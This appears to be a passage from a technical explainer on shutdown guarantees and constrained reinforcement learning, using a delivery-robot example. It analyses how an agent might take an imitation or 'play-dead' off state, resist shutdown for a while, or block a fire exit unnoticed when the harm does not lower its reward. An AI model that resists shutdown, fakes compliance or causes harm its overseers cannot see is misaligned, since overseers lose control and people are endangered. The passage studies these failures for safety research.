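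In this construction, every route to the real off state leads to the imitation instead, so no policy can shut down, whatever its value. The guarantee would also fail if both states were available. Their values would be almost equal because they differ mainly in what happens thousands of steps later, so even a small tolerance would let a near-optimal policy choose either one.

Even without an imitation, the guarantee is limited. The proof doesn't give a convenient value for δ, which may be far smaller than any realistic change between testing and use. Adding a 1/N chance of shutdown to every step makes any MDP safe by this definition, with an average time to shutdown of at most N, but the agent may do a lot of harm first. It may also resist for a while before shutting down. And the theorem requires the agent to be near-optimal for a reward the designer can compute, although this reward needn't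 reflect what people want.

Gunter and colleagues prove a separate result for a fixed policy, such as a language model, that might not maximise any known reward. The result limits how fast the policy's probability of shutting down can fall with small changes to its inputs and environment. It applies to language models because their output probabilities change smoothly with the internal representation of the input. However, a more capable model's representations of tests and real use may differ more, which makes the change larger and the guarantee weaker.

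### Keeping safety apart from reward

Measuring danger separately can avoid several of these problems. If the reward for pressing on were 31, the robot would have to strand itself to achieve the optimal value, but a limit on danger would still forbid this. Extra deliveries can't offset extra danger, and an error in the reward doesn't change the probability of reaching a listed bad state. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to optimising a reward alone.

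Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. A list of failures is easier to write than a reward in one respect, because the designer only has to say whether each state is bad. But the constraints don't limit failures that the list omits. If the delivery robot's list includes stranding but not blocking a fire exit, a policy that always blocks the exit can have a measured danger of zero. If blocking the exit also saves time, maximising reward will favour that policy.

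Listing a harmless state as bad is a less serious mistake, because the robot loses some reward by avoiding that state. The boundary can be hard to draw, since a designer who classified states by watching the robot in each one for an hour might count the play-dead state as off.

The designer also has to decide how much danger to allow. Satija and colleagues criticise constrained reinforcement learning for assuming that people know these limits in advance, and instead use the baseline's performance on each signal as the limits. The designer then doesn't have to choose a number, but accepts whatever risks the baseline already carries.

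A value bound can limit some failures that nobody listed. Suppose blocking the fire exit led the building's owner to ban the robot, and the ban reduced the reward from future deliveries by 1,000. An optimal robot would avoid blocking the exit, and a tolerance of 1 would limit the discounted probability of blocking it to about 0.1%. This works only if the harm reduces the reward. If the exit stays blocked and nobody notices until there is a fire, the robot's deliveries continue as before, and neither the list nor the value bound excludes a policy that blocks the exit.
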